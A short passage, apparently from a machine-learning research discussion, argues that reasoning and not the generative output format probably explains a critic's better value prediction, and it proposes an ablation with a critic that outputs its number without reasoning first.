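Reasoning is the more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the generative output format. Testing a critic that writes its number immediately, without reasoning first, would separate the two. If the complexity argument is right, this critic should predict values about as badly as the classifier, even though it learned by next-token prediction.
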